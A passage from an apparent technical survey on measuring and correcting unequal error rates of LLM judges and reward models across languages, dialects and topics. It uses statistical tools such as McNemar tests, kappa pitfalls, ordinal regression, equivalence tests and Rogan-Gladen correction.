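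The number of changed verdicts overstates the effect on a comparison, because some changes cancel. Switching GPT-4.1-mini from English to Chinese changed about 10% of its verdicts from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 6 points. Ordinary instability may also account for many of the changes. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 12.1% of the English cases, and Yin did not include a control in which the English text was only reworded. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of unequal error, because random instability alone would not make all four judges do best in English.

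Yin tested four judges for a language preference by showing them English answers beside their Chinese translations and allowing ties. The judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. In the rest, all four picked the Chinese version more often than the English one.

### Conflicting directions

| Study | What the grader saw | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | The worse response of each pair | A score for one response | Higher scores in lower-resource languages |
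| Fu and Liu | Correct answers only | A verdict or grade for one response | Low consistency, especially in lower-resource languages |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer in one language | A forced choice | Lower accuracy in Asian and African languages |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | An English answer and one in another language | A forced choice | English mostly favoured |
| Yin | One answer in English and in Chinese | A choice with ties allowed | Mostly ties, otherwise Chinese favoured |

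Findings conflict most sharply on scores for single responses. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores to text in lower-resource languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that judges give such text higher scores. The language of the judge's instructions could explain the difference, since Fu and Liu wrote theirs in English while Zhou, Resck and colleagues translated theirs. But the reward models also gave higher scores to text in lower-resource languages, and they received no instructions.

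A more likely explanation is that the studies graded answers of different quality. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, and Zhou, Resck and colleagues used only the worse ones. Suppose a judge gives good English answers an average of 4.8 and bad ones 2.8. In a language it reads poorly, it has more trouble telling them apart, so its scores move towards a default of 4 and average 4.4 and 3.4. The judge would then seem too lenient in that language in a study of bad answers, and too harsh in a study of good ones.

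Two details in Zhou, Resck and colleagues' results fit this account. The reward models' scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Pairwise accuracy also varied by language, which a pure offset could not cause. One reward model's accuracy fell from 99% on English chat to 74% on Hebrew. Scoring the better responses in the same way would test the idea. If it is right, the grader has a lower J in lower-resource languages, which would make a model that mostly answers well look worse than it is in those languages and a model that mostly answers badly look better.

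According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hada and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings in nine languages. They found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when the human raters disagreed with one another, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

The results for English may conflict because the formats differ. A judge that has to choose will reveal even a slight preference, which the option of a tie would hide. The choice of languages may also matter, since Yin tested only Chinese, in which the judges are fairly strong. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that a bias measured in one format carries over to another.

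### Uncertainty and other proposed causes

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that graders score more leniently when they are less certain what good text looks like. They measured a model's uncertainty about a response by summing −log p over its tokens (word fragments), where p is the probability the model gave each token. They used the sum instead of the more usual per-token average because tokenizers split unfamiliar languages into more tokens, so averaging hides differences in uncertainty between languages. For one model, the sum ranged from 3,603 in English to 9,441 in Hebrew, while the per-token average was almost the same in both.

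Languages whose text was less predictable to the models also received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Other signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement among a judge's repeated verdicts, were also associated with higher scores. But the 0.81 comes from averaging over all the reward models and tasks. Within the 16 combinations of model and task, the correlation averages 0.38, and in one it is −0.66. In 15 of the 16, scores still varied with language after the team controlled for predictability.

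If uncertainty caused the leniency, more surprising responses within a single language should also score higher. On the difficult chat tasks, they scored higher in all 23 languages with one reward model but lower in all 23 with another.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested a related idea, that judges simply favour text with low perplexity, a measure of surprise per token. They found a weak tendency of this kind in M-Prometheus, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Language again had an effect that perplexity did not explain, and the effect was largest for Yoruba. More surprising text therefore tends to get higher scores when graders score responses one at a time, but to lose when a judge chooses between two. Either uncertainty affects grading differently in the two formats, or it is a proxy for something else, such as the amount of training data in each language.

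Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) emphasize training data as the explanation in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, their review of 43 studies. Developers train safeguard models such as Llama Guard, which label text as safe or unsafe, mainly on English text that reflects Western norms. That would make errors more common in other languages, but we can't predict from this whether they will be misses or false alarms.

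Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi and concluded that it was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing what was missing. In one case, the model called a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe even though it had no warning either.

### How few studies check

Researchers rarely look for unequal errors in the languages where they are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. The titles or abstracts of 650 papers mentioned language models as judges or evaluators. Only 49 of those also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and the survey team read them and found that 33 used a model to judge outputs. The search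 would have missed papers that named a language but used none of those terms, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, which was sometimes only English. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not check their judges at all, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages. Nearly half of the 33 relied on a single family of judge models, so they could not even compare judges with each other.

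### Topics

There is less evidence on topics, and much of it concerns agreement between judges. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the six judges agreed moderately on the safety of responses about violence and similar harms, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61 depending on the language. For responses about advice and automated decisions, alpha was about zero in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of those responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields, and the other judges mostly disagreed. A researcher who used Haiku as the judge would report that the model behaves much worse on advice than on violence, while one who used GPT-4o-mini would not. Without reference labels we can't say which researcher would be right, and the judges may just be applying different definitions of "safe".

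The problem was smaller for criteria that depend on something visible in the text. On violence and similar harms, agreement between the judges (alpha) was about 0.9 on whether the response was a refusal, but close to zero on whether it was culturally sensitive.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell more outside English in psychology, business and economics than in mathematics and engineering. Testing a judge on translated mathematics problems would therefore underestimate its errors on social science in the same language.

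Health is one of the few fields with reference labels from experts. In HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, physicians decide whether a response to a medical conversation meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the original grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). Agreement among the physicians, also measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. No grader can agree with every physician when the physicians disagree with one another, so a grader's measured error is likely to be larger in the themes where they disagree most, even if it judges every theme equally well.

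Changing the grader can also change the gap between a model's scores on different kinds of criteria, even when the two graders are about equally accurate overall. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma's macro F1 against the physicians' labels was 0.698, almost the same as GPT-4.1's. But when it graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, its scores were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's own on criteria that reflect a consensus of physicians, and higher on the full benchmark and on its hard subset. The team concluded that no single constant could correct the difference and stopped comparing its scores with published ones.

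In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, agreement between two physicians had an F1 of 0.744, compared with 0.728 on the overlapping English cases. So if a grader does much worse in one of these languages, noisier human labels are probably not the reason.

### Dialect

The best-known early case of unequal error is in toxicity classifiers, programs that flag offensive text. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that both these programs and the people who labelled their training data were more likely to label tweets in African American Language (AAL) as offensive, according to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). If the people share the program's bias, comparing the program's output with their labels will hide much of the error.

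A similar problem exists between whole languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, would moderate about four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. Higher scores from this classifier indicate more toxic text, so a language whose scores run high is treated more harshly, rather than more leniently as in the experiment with 23 languages.

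Recent work examines whether language models have the same fault. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) extends a set of human-labelled statements to many dialects and proposes measuring a model's agreement with people separately from its consistency across languages and across dialects. The grading format affects dialect bias too, as the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) indicates.

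Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used fixed rules to convert the texts into African American Language (AAL), then counted how often each model scored the preferred response higher. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model scored the refusal higher when the prompt was in standard English, but scored the response that gave out the PIN higher when the prompt was in AAL.

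They also compared the raw scores of matching texts. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher than the rule-based AAL version, mostly by a wide margin. But when the team used 2,365 AAL texts written by people, paired with human translations into standard English, nine models scored the AAL version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

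The rule-based conversion may be responsible for part of the penalty. AAL speakers rated the naturalness of text from one set of the rules at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model may give awkward text lower scores in any dialect. The conversion could also explain part of the lower accuracy on AAL, since Mire and colleagues measured accuracy only on converted text. The test on human-written text has a different flaw, because it gave the models texts without prompts, which is not how people normally use them.

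## Testing whether a grader treats groups differently

One grader may have a bias that another lacks, so researchers have to test their own grader on the groups they want to compare. Tests that use human labels cost more than tests that don't, but they measure the error that distorts the gap between groups. The tests without labels are cheap enough to run in every language.

### Tests without human labels

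The simplest test is the experiment with translated copies of the same responses. Researchers can compare the average scores, which differed significantly between languages for all eight main graders that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested. If the right verdicts are known, it is better to compare the verdicts on each response and its translation. Yin used McNemar's test, which counts only the verdicts that changed between right and wrong and checks whether changes were equally common in both directions. For all four judges, switching from English to Chinese, or to a mixture of the two, changed significantly more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

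The translated copies must keep the original's errors, because a translator who fixes the worse answer changes the correct verdict. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error, then ran an automatic check for missing text and altered numbers, which flagged 19 of the 419 items. With those items excluded, the judges still changed 9% to 14% of their verdicts. The check would not have caught a translation that corrected a reasoning error.

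Researchers can also test a grader using modified copies of the responses they are evaluating. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had Gemma 3 27B grade responses in their original language and again in English translation. The two sets of scores had similar distributions in most languages but differed slightly in Zulu.

Researchers can also damage good responses themselves, so that they know the right verdict in advance. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) took ten good responses in each of four languages and damaged them in five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names and padding the text with repeated sentences. Each kind of damage had a mild and a severe version. The judge, a compressed version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, compared every damaged response with its original in both orders, giving 200 verdicts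 per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

Accuracy is the share of non-tied verdicts in which the judge chose the original. The reliability score combines accuracy with consistency between the two orders, and deducts penalties for favouring one position or the longer text. KC suggests a minimum score of 0.65, which would rule this judge out for Swahili. The weights and the threshold are KC's choices, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret than the reliability scores.

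The judge was 17.5 points less accurate in Swahili than in Hindi. If all the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 9 to 26 points. But each language has only ten original responses, with 20 verdicts on each. If verdicts on the same response have a correlation of just 0.2, the interval includes zero. KC acknowledges that the sample is too small for stable estimates. The damage may also differ between languages, since the program that deletes names relies partly on capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have.

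Like other pairwise tests within one language, *BabelJudge* cannot detect general leniency towards that language. Grading each response on its own avoids this problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it, and a second model graded them separately. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%. It passed both responses in 21.7% and failed both in 22.7%. It therefore passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the rubric (its sensitivity) and failed 60% of those meant to violate it (its specificity), which gives a J of 0.20. Repeating the experiment in each language would give rough error rates for each, though someone would still have to check that the responses satisfy or violate the rubric as intended.

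Real responses differ between groups in more than language. A model may write shorter answers in Swahili, refuse more often or mix in English words. It may also produce more borderline cases, and then even a grader that treats every copy identically will have unequal error rates. Deliberate damage is also cruder than most real mistakes, and KC notes that *BabelJudge* does not cover subtle factual errors or fluently written fabrications. A bad result on these tests is a good reason to distrust a comparison, but a grader that does well on them may still make unequal errors on real responses.

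### Counting errors in each group

With human labels, researchers can count a grader's errors on real responses. The principle for comparing those errors across groups comes from educational testing, where an exam question may work differently for different groups of students. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, explains that researchers must compare people with the same true level of what the question measures, because groups can have different average results even on a fair question. For a grader, this means comparing sensitivity and specificity across groups.

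The table shows an invented random sample of 200 responses per language, with 95% intervals in brackets. The error rates have Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well with small counts.

| | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% |
| Apparent rate | 11% | 11% |
| Misses among true positives | 2 of 20: 10% (3 to 30) | 20 of 40: 50% (35 to 65) |
| False alarms among true negatives | 4 of 180: 2.2% (0.9 to 5.6) | 2 of 160: 1.3% (0.3 to 4.4) |
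| Signed bias, in points | +1.0 (−1.4 to +3.4) | −9.0 (−13.4 to −4.6) |

The estimate of signed bias (false alarms minus misses, divided by 200) is fairly precise because it uses all 200 responses, while the English miss rate depends on only 20. Signed bias is 10 points lower in B than in English, with an interval of 5 to 15 points, so the grader has hidden a real gap. However, signed bias depends on the true rate, so the estimate may not hold for another model that misbehaves more or less often.

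### Why agreement statistics mislead

Many researchers report Cohen's kappa instead of these counts. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often the grader and the people would match if they labelled independently, each at their own overall rate. When one label dominates, as *AdversaBench* (2026) explains, expected agreement rises towards observed agreement and kappa collapses. Here is a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are both fixed at 0.90:

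| True rate | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

If these were three languages, anyone comparing F1, correlation or kappa would conclude that the grader was much worse in the third, although its error rates are the same in all three. Accuracy is constant only because sensitivity equals specificity. Kappa can also be the same when error rates differ. If half the responses are positive and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99, kappa is 0.59, as in the second row.

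The effect is large in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on "yes", but had a kappa of only 0.18. With the same number of agreements split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend Gwet's AC1, which depends less on the true rate. But AC1 does not separate misses from false alarms either, so it cannot show which way a grader is biased.

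Even so, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa over F1 because kappa is supposedly robust to class imbalance. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. Some of that range may reflect how often each criterion applied rather than how well the judges applied it.

Correlation has another weakness with scores, because it doesn't change if the grader adds a point to every score in one language. J avoids both problems, but it can be the same in two languages even when the grader's error rates differ. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80 in one language, and these values are swapped in another. J is 0.70 in both, yet the grader would report a true rate of 10% as 27% in the first language and 17% in the second.

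Pooling groups can also hide a failure in one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could replace one human rater without much reducing agreement among the raters. On a conversational-safety dataset, four models passed when the test included all the raters, but three of them failed when it included only the Latinx raters. The study grouped raters rather than responses, but pooling groups of responses can hide a failure in the same way.

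### A regression with a grader-by-group term

Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression for graders that give scores, say from 1 to 10. They assume that each score reflects a hidden continuous quantity, φ, divided into categories by cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on. The *ordered logistic* model is

logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A higher φ makes high scores more likely. To compare two languages, one can write φ as

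φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂L + β₃GL

Here G is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for a human, and L is +1 for language B and −1 for English. The paper uses similar interaction terms for graders and the models they grade. The grader's φ exceeds the human's by 2β₁ + 2β₃ in B and by 2β₁ − 2β₃ in English, so this gap is 4β₃ larger in B. If β₃ is 0.1, the grader's odds of giving a score above any cutpoint, relative to the human's, are e^0.4, or 1.49, times as high in B as in English.

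The quantity 4β₃ is also the gap between languages in the grader's scores minus the gap in human scores, so it directly measures the distortion of the gap, in log-odds. With yes/no labels, the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression. For the sample of 200 responses per language, 4β₃ is −0.81, because the odds of a positive label are 2.25 times as high in B as in A when people label the responses, but equal when the grader does.

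Dubois and colleagues fit the model by Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each coefficient. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the work, recommends this approach partly because evaluation data are often limited and noisy. All the paper's examples use simulated data, as do those in the 2026 version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, so they show how to do the analysis but are not evidence about real graders. In one simulation, the regression showed that people consistently gave higher scores than the automated graders. Krippendorff's alpha, which was below zero, made the disagreement look random, but it rose substantially once the team removed that difference.

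Others have fitted related models to real ratings. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate 5,990 social media comments for hatefulness, on a scale calibrated from human ratings. They estimated an interaction term for each combination of model and targeted group, with 14 groups in all. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 13 at the loosest level they marked (10%). All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used an ordinal regression to compare experts with four language models as raters of simulated counselling sessions. For all five outcomes, the differences between the AI counsellors depended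 on the rater.

β₃ can be zero even when error rates differ between groups, because unequal errors can cancel. When there is a real gap between the groups, equal error rates shrink it and make β₃ nonzero. Regressing the grader's verdict on the reference label, the group and their interaction tests the error rates directly. The model with β₃ also assumes that the grader shifts all scores in a language by the same amount on the hidden scale. If the grader underrates good answers in B and overrates bad ones, as one that reads B poorly might, the two shifts can cancel and leave β₃ near zero.

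### When a test finds no difference

A non-significant result can mean that the grader treats the groups alike, or that the sample is too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, says researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that there is no effect. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether a model's error rate varied with the human evaluator's demographic group. None of its 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, and for two of the three datasets the paper concludes that error does not differ across groups. In the third, the error rate was 38% for Black evaluators and 23% to 30% for the other ethnic groups. That result was not significant either, so the tests could miss differences of 8 to 15 points.

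For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the grader misses 10% of positives in English and 20% in language B, researchers need about 200 labelled positives per language to detect the difference reliably. With 50 per language, the chance of detecting it is below 30%. If the false-alarm rates are 2% and 12%, about 100 labelled negatives per language are enough. Finding enough positives is usually harder. At a true rate of 10%, finding 200 takes about 2,000 randomly chosen responses per language, and at 1% it takes 20,000, unless researchers select likely positives. Small differences in false-alarm rates are also hard to detect, though they matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 labelled negatives per language.

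It makes more sense to ask whether the grader's errors could change the gap enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest distortion they would accept. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a distortion above the margin and one to rule out a distortion equally far below zero. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives the usual shortcut, which is to conclude equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Its interval for the difference between two systems ran from +0.002 to +0.229 on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25. The interval excluded zero, so the difference was probably real, but it was small enough to ignore by that standard.

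Suppose the apparent gap is ten points and the conclusion would survive an error of three. The difference in signed bias must then be between −3 and +3 points. If the grader disagrees with people on 3% of English responses and 5% of responses in language B, about 760 random responses per language give an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within this range when the biases are equal. A smaller sample makes the test harder to pass, so nobody can pass it by labelling too few responses. The test also allows for errors that cancel out, because they don't change the gap.

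The margin needs a justification, preferably before anyone sees the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reported results for 5 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) based its margin on how much human annotators differ from one another. Omar and colleagues likewise allow a 10% increase in human disagreement. A margin based on human disagreement is reasonable for deciding whether to replace an annotator, but less suitable for comparing groups, because it permits larger errors in the groups where people disagree more. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

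Dubois and colleagues mention a common default for regressions that treats effects within ±0.18 in log-odds as negligible. A shift of 0.18 would raise a rate of 10% to an apparent 11.7%. That increase hardly matters for a ten-point gap between groups, but it could account for all of a gap of one or two points.

Equivalence tests can also check whether the edited copies used in tests that need no human labels match the originals in quality. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people rated 250 pairs of original and edited responses for each of two kinds of edit. The ratings showed no significant difference in quality. Since this alone doesn't prove equal quality, the paper also reports an equivalence test, which showed that the average difference was within 0.30 points on a five-point scale.

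## Correcting each group's rate with sensitivity and specificity

Researchers who have estimated a grader's sensitivity and specificity in each group can use them to estimate the group's true rate from its apparent rate. Epidemiologists have made the same correction since Rogan and Gladen showed, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

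### Solving for the true rate

The apparent rate equals J × true rate + (1 − specificity). Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by J gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the example where the grader hid a real gap, it flagged 10.8% of responses in both English and language B, although the true rates were 10% and 20%. In B its sensitivity was 0.50 and its specificity 0.99, so J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.49 and the corrected rate is (0.108 − 0.01)/0.49, or 20%. For English the same formula gives (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88, or 10%, which restores the ten-point gap.

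The formula is undefined when J is zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it still works when J is negative, as long as the error rates are correct.

With more than two labels, a table C replaces the two error rates. Each column of C shows how the grader labels responses with one true label. Take the earlier grader that sorts responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and calls 20% of the full answers partial:

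| | True refusal | True partial answer | True full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled refusal** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Labelled partial** | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Labelled full** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If t is the column of true shares and a is the column of apparent shares, then a = Ct, so the correction is t = C⁻¹a. Here, the corrected share of full answers is the apparent share divided by 0.8, and the corrected share of partial answers is the apparent share minus a quarter of the apparent share of full answers. In B, 24% full and 16% partial become 30% and 10%. In English, 8% and 12% become 10% and 10%, so the false gap in partial answers disappears.

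Lee and colleagues tried the matrix form on simulated review scores for 1,000 papers, with 200 labelled papers and six categories. The simulated judge gave too many scores near the middle of the scale, including 312 weak accepts when the true count was 250. The correction reduced this to 265. It helped much less with weak rejects, changing the count from 322 to 280 when the true count was 300. Six categories require estimating 30 separate error rates, and only about ten of the 200 labelled papers would be strong rejects. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

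### Pooled error rates leave the gap wrong

A researcher might pool the labels from both languages and estimate one sensitivity and one specificity. In the hidden case, with 1,000 responses per language, the grader flags 190 of the 300 unsafe responses and passes 1,674 of the 1,700 safe ones. The pooled sensitivity is 0.633, the pooled specificity is 0.985, and J is 0.618. The corrected rate is then 15% in both English and B, which gives the right average over the two languages but leaves the estimated gap at zero.

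In *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that correcting with pooled error rates gives an overall rate with little bias, even when the errors vary between subgroups, if the validation sample is a simple random sample of the target population. A team that tests its correction only on the overall rate could therefore miss bias in the group rates.

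Pooling cannot repair the gap because the specificity cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other. As Fiedler shows, what remains is

corrected gap = apparent gap / J

So if J is positive, correcting both groups with the same error rates can widen the observed gap but can't change its sign. If grader errors have hidden a real gap, the corrected gap is still zero, and if they have reversed it, the correction makes the reversal larger. In the reversed case, where B is truly ten points less safe but looks 2.0 points safer, correcting with pooled error rates would make it look 3.6 points safer.

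### The cost in precision

A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance has three sources:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here a is the apparent rate among n graded responses, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled negatives and positives. The table applies the formula to the hidden case with 2,000 graded and 200 labelled responses per language.

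| Contribution to the variance (squared percentage points) | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Graded responses | 0.62 | 2.01 |
| Labelled negatives | 1.14 | 1.65 |
| Labelled positives | 0.58 | 10.41 |
| Total | 2.34 | 14.07 |
| Standard error, in points | 1.5 | 3.8 |

Adding the variances gives a standard error of about 4.1 points for the gap, so the 95% interval around the ten-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from the 40 labelled positives in B. Grading an unlimited number of responses would only reduce the standard error to 3.7 points.

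Using only the 200 human labels per language would give a more precise estimate of the gap, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The corrected rate is more precise than the human labels alone in English, but less precise in B, where J is low.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both q and the number of graded responses is unlimited. With a large validation sample, the corrected rate then has a lower variance than the human labels if

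true rate × (1 − true rate) > q(1 − q) / J²

This holds for true rates between 17% and 83% at q = 0.90, and between 6% and 94% at q = 0.95. For behaviour as rare as 1%, both error rates would have to be below about 1%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

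The correction can be very imprecise with few labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* used other votes from the same site to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with fewer than 50 labelled votes for each pair and judges whose J was between about 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the corrected win rates were on average 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale.

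Some analysts ignore this uncertainty and treat sensitivity and specificity as known. In the running example, doing so would shrink the standard error of the gap from 4.1 points to 1.6. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, explains that intervals computed this way can be unreasonably narrow when the validation sample is small or moderate.

Correcting can increase the total error (the root mean square), which combines bias with random variation. Fiedler credits this observation to Greiner, who made it about disease surveys in 2003. In the hidden case, the raw English rate is only 0.8 points too high, and correcting it raises its total error from 1.1 points to 1.5. Correcting can also increase the total error of a gap. In the equal-errors case, the raw gap is 8.8 points instead of ten, and with the same sample sizes, correcting each language separately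 raises the gap's total error from 1.6 points to 2.4. But in the hidden case, where the raw gap is off by ten points, correcting cuts the total error from 10.0 points to 4.1.

### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

The formula gives a negative rate when the apparent rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, and a rate above 100% when the apparent rate exceeds the estimated sensitivity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues describe such values as incompatible, because no true rate could produce that apparent rate with those error rates. This may happen by chance, or because the validation sample doesn't represent the responses the grader is scoring.

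The paper's own example comes close to producing a negative corrected rate. Among 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 had a positive rapid test for HIV, an apparent rate of 5.3%. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, and one of them tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.7%. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and −1.0% with two.

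The same problem arises in safety evaluations of rare behaviour. If 1% of responses are unsafe and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, a validation sample with 200 safe responses will produce a corrected rate below zero about one time in five, however many responses the grader scores.

When a corrected rate comes out negative, a common remedy is to report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The estimated false-alarm rate was 3.2%, so any apparent rate below that was corrected to zero. This is sensible for a single rate but risky for a gap between groups, because setting negative estimates to zero raises the average estimate, more so in the group where the behaviour is rarer. It is better to subtract the untruncated estimates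 and give an interval for the difference.

The correction is useless if the grader flags nothing, because the formula can then give only zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, a judge monitoring agents that carry out transactions raised no flags in the main batch.

Small validation samples also make the intervals unreliable. If a grader makes no false alarms on 30 labelled negatives, the variance formula treats its specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use an adjustment by Lang and Reiczigel that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to both the labelled positives and the labelled negatives. In this example, the specificity becomes 31/32. The adjustment also adds about two positives and two negatives to the graded responses, shifts the centre of the interval slightly and limits the interval to the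 range 0 to 1.

Lee and colleagues simulated 200 labelled responses and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and real votes from Chatbot Arena, the adjusted intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

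### Reusing error rates

Estimating the error rates once and using them for every group avoids the expense of collecting human labels in each one. If the rates are equal across groups, this also makes the corrected gap more precise. In the equal-errors case, pooling the labels from both languages reduces the gap's standard error from 2.4 points to 1.4.

Lee and colleagues state that such reuse assumes the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the new data as in the validation sample, though the true rate may differ. They consider this realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. In a simulation, they kept the true accuracy at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation sample. Of the methods they tested, only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased.

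They also concede that the length or style of a response, or the type of prompt, could affect the judge. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses and correcting each kind separately. Language and topic could affect the judge in the same way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how much can depend on the assumption that error rates are constant. It applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 pairs, and it lists this assumption as a limitation.

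Fiedler examined what happens when the assumption fails. If one group is corrected with error rates borrowed from another, the error in its corrected rate is

[true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] / J of the lending group

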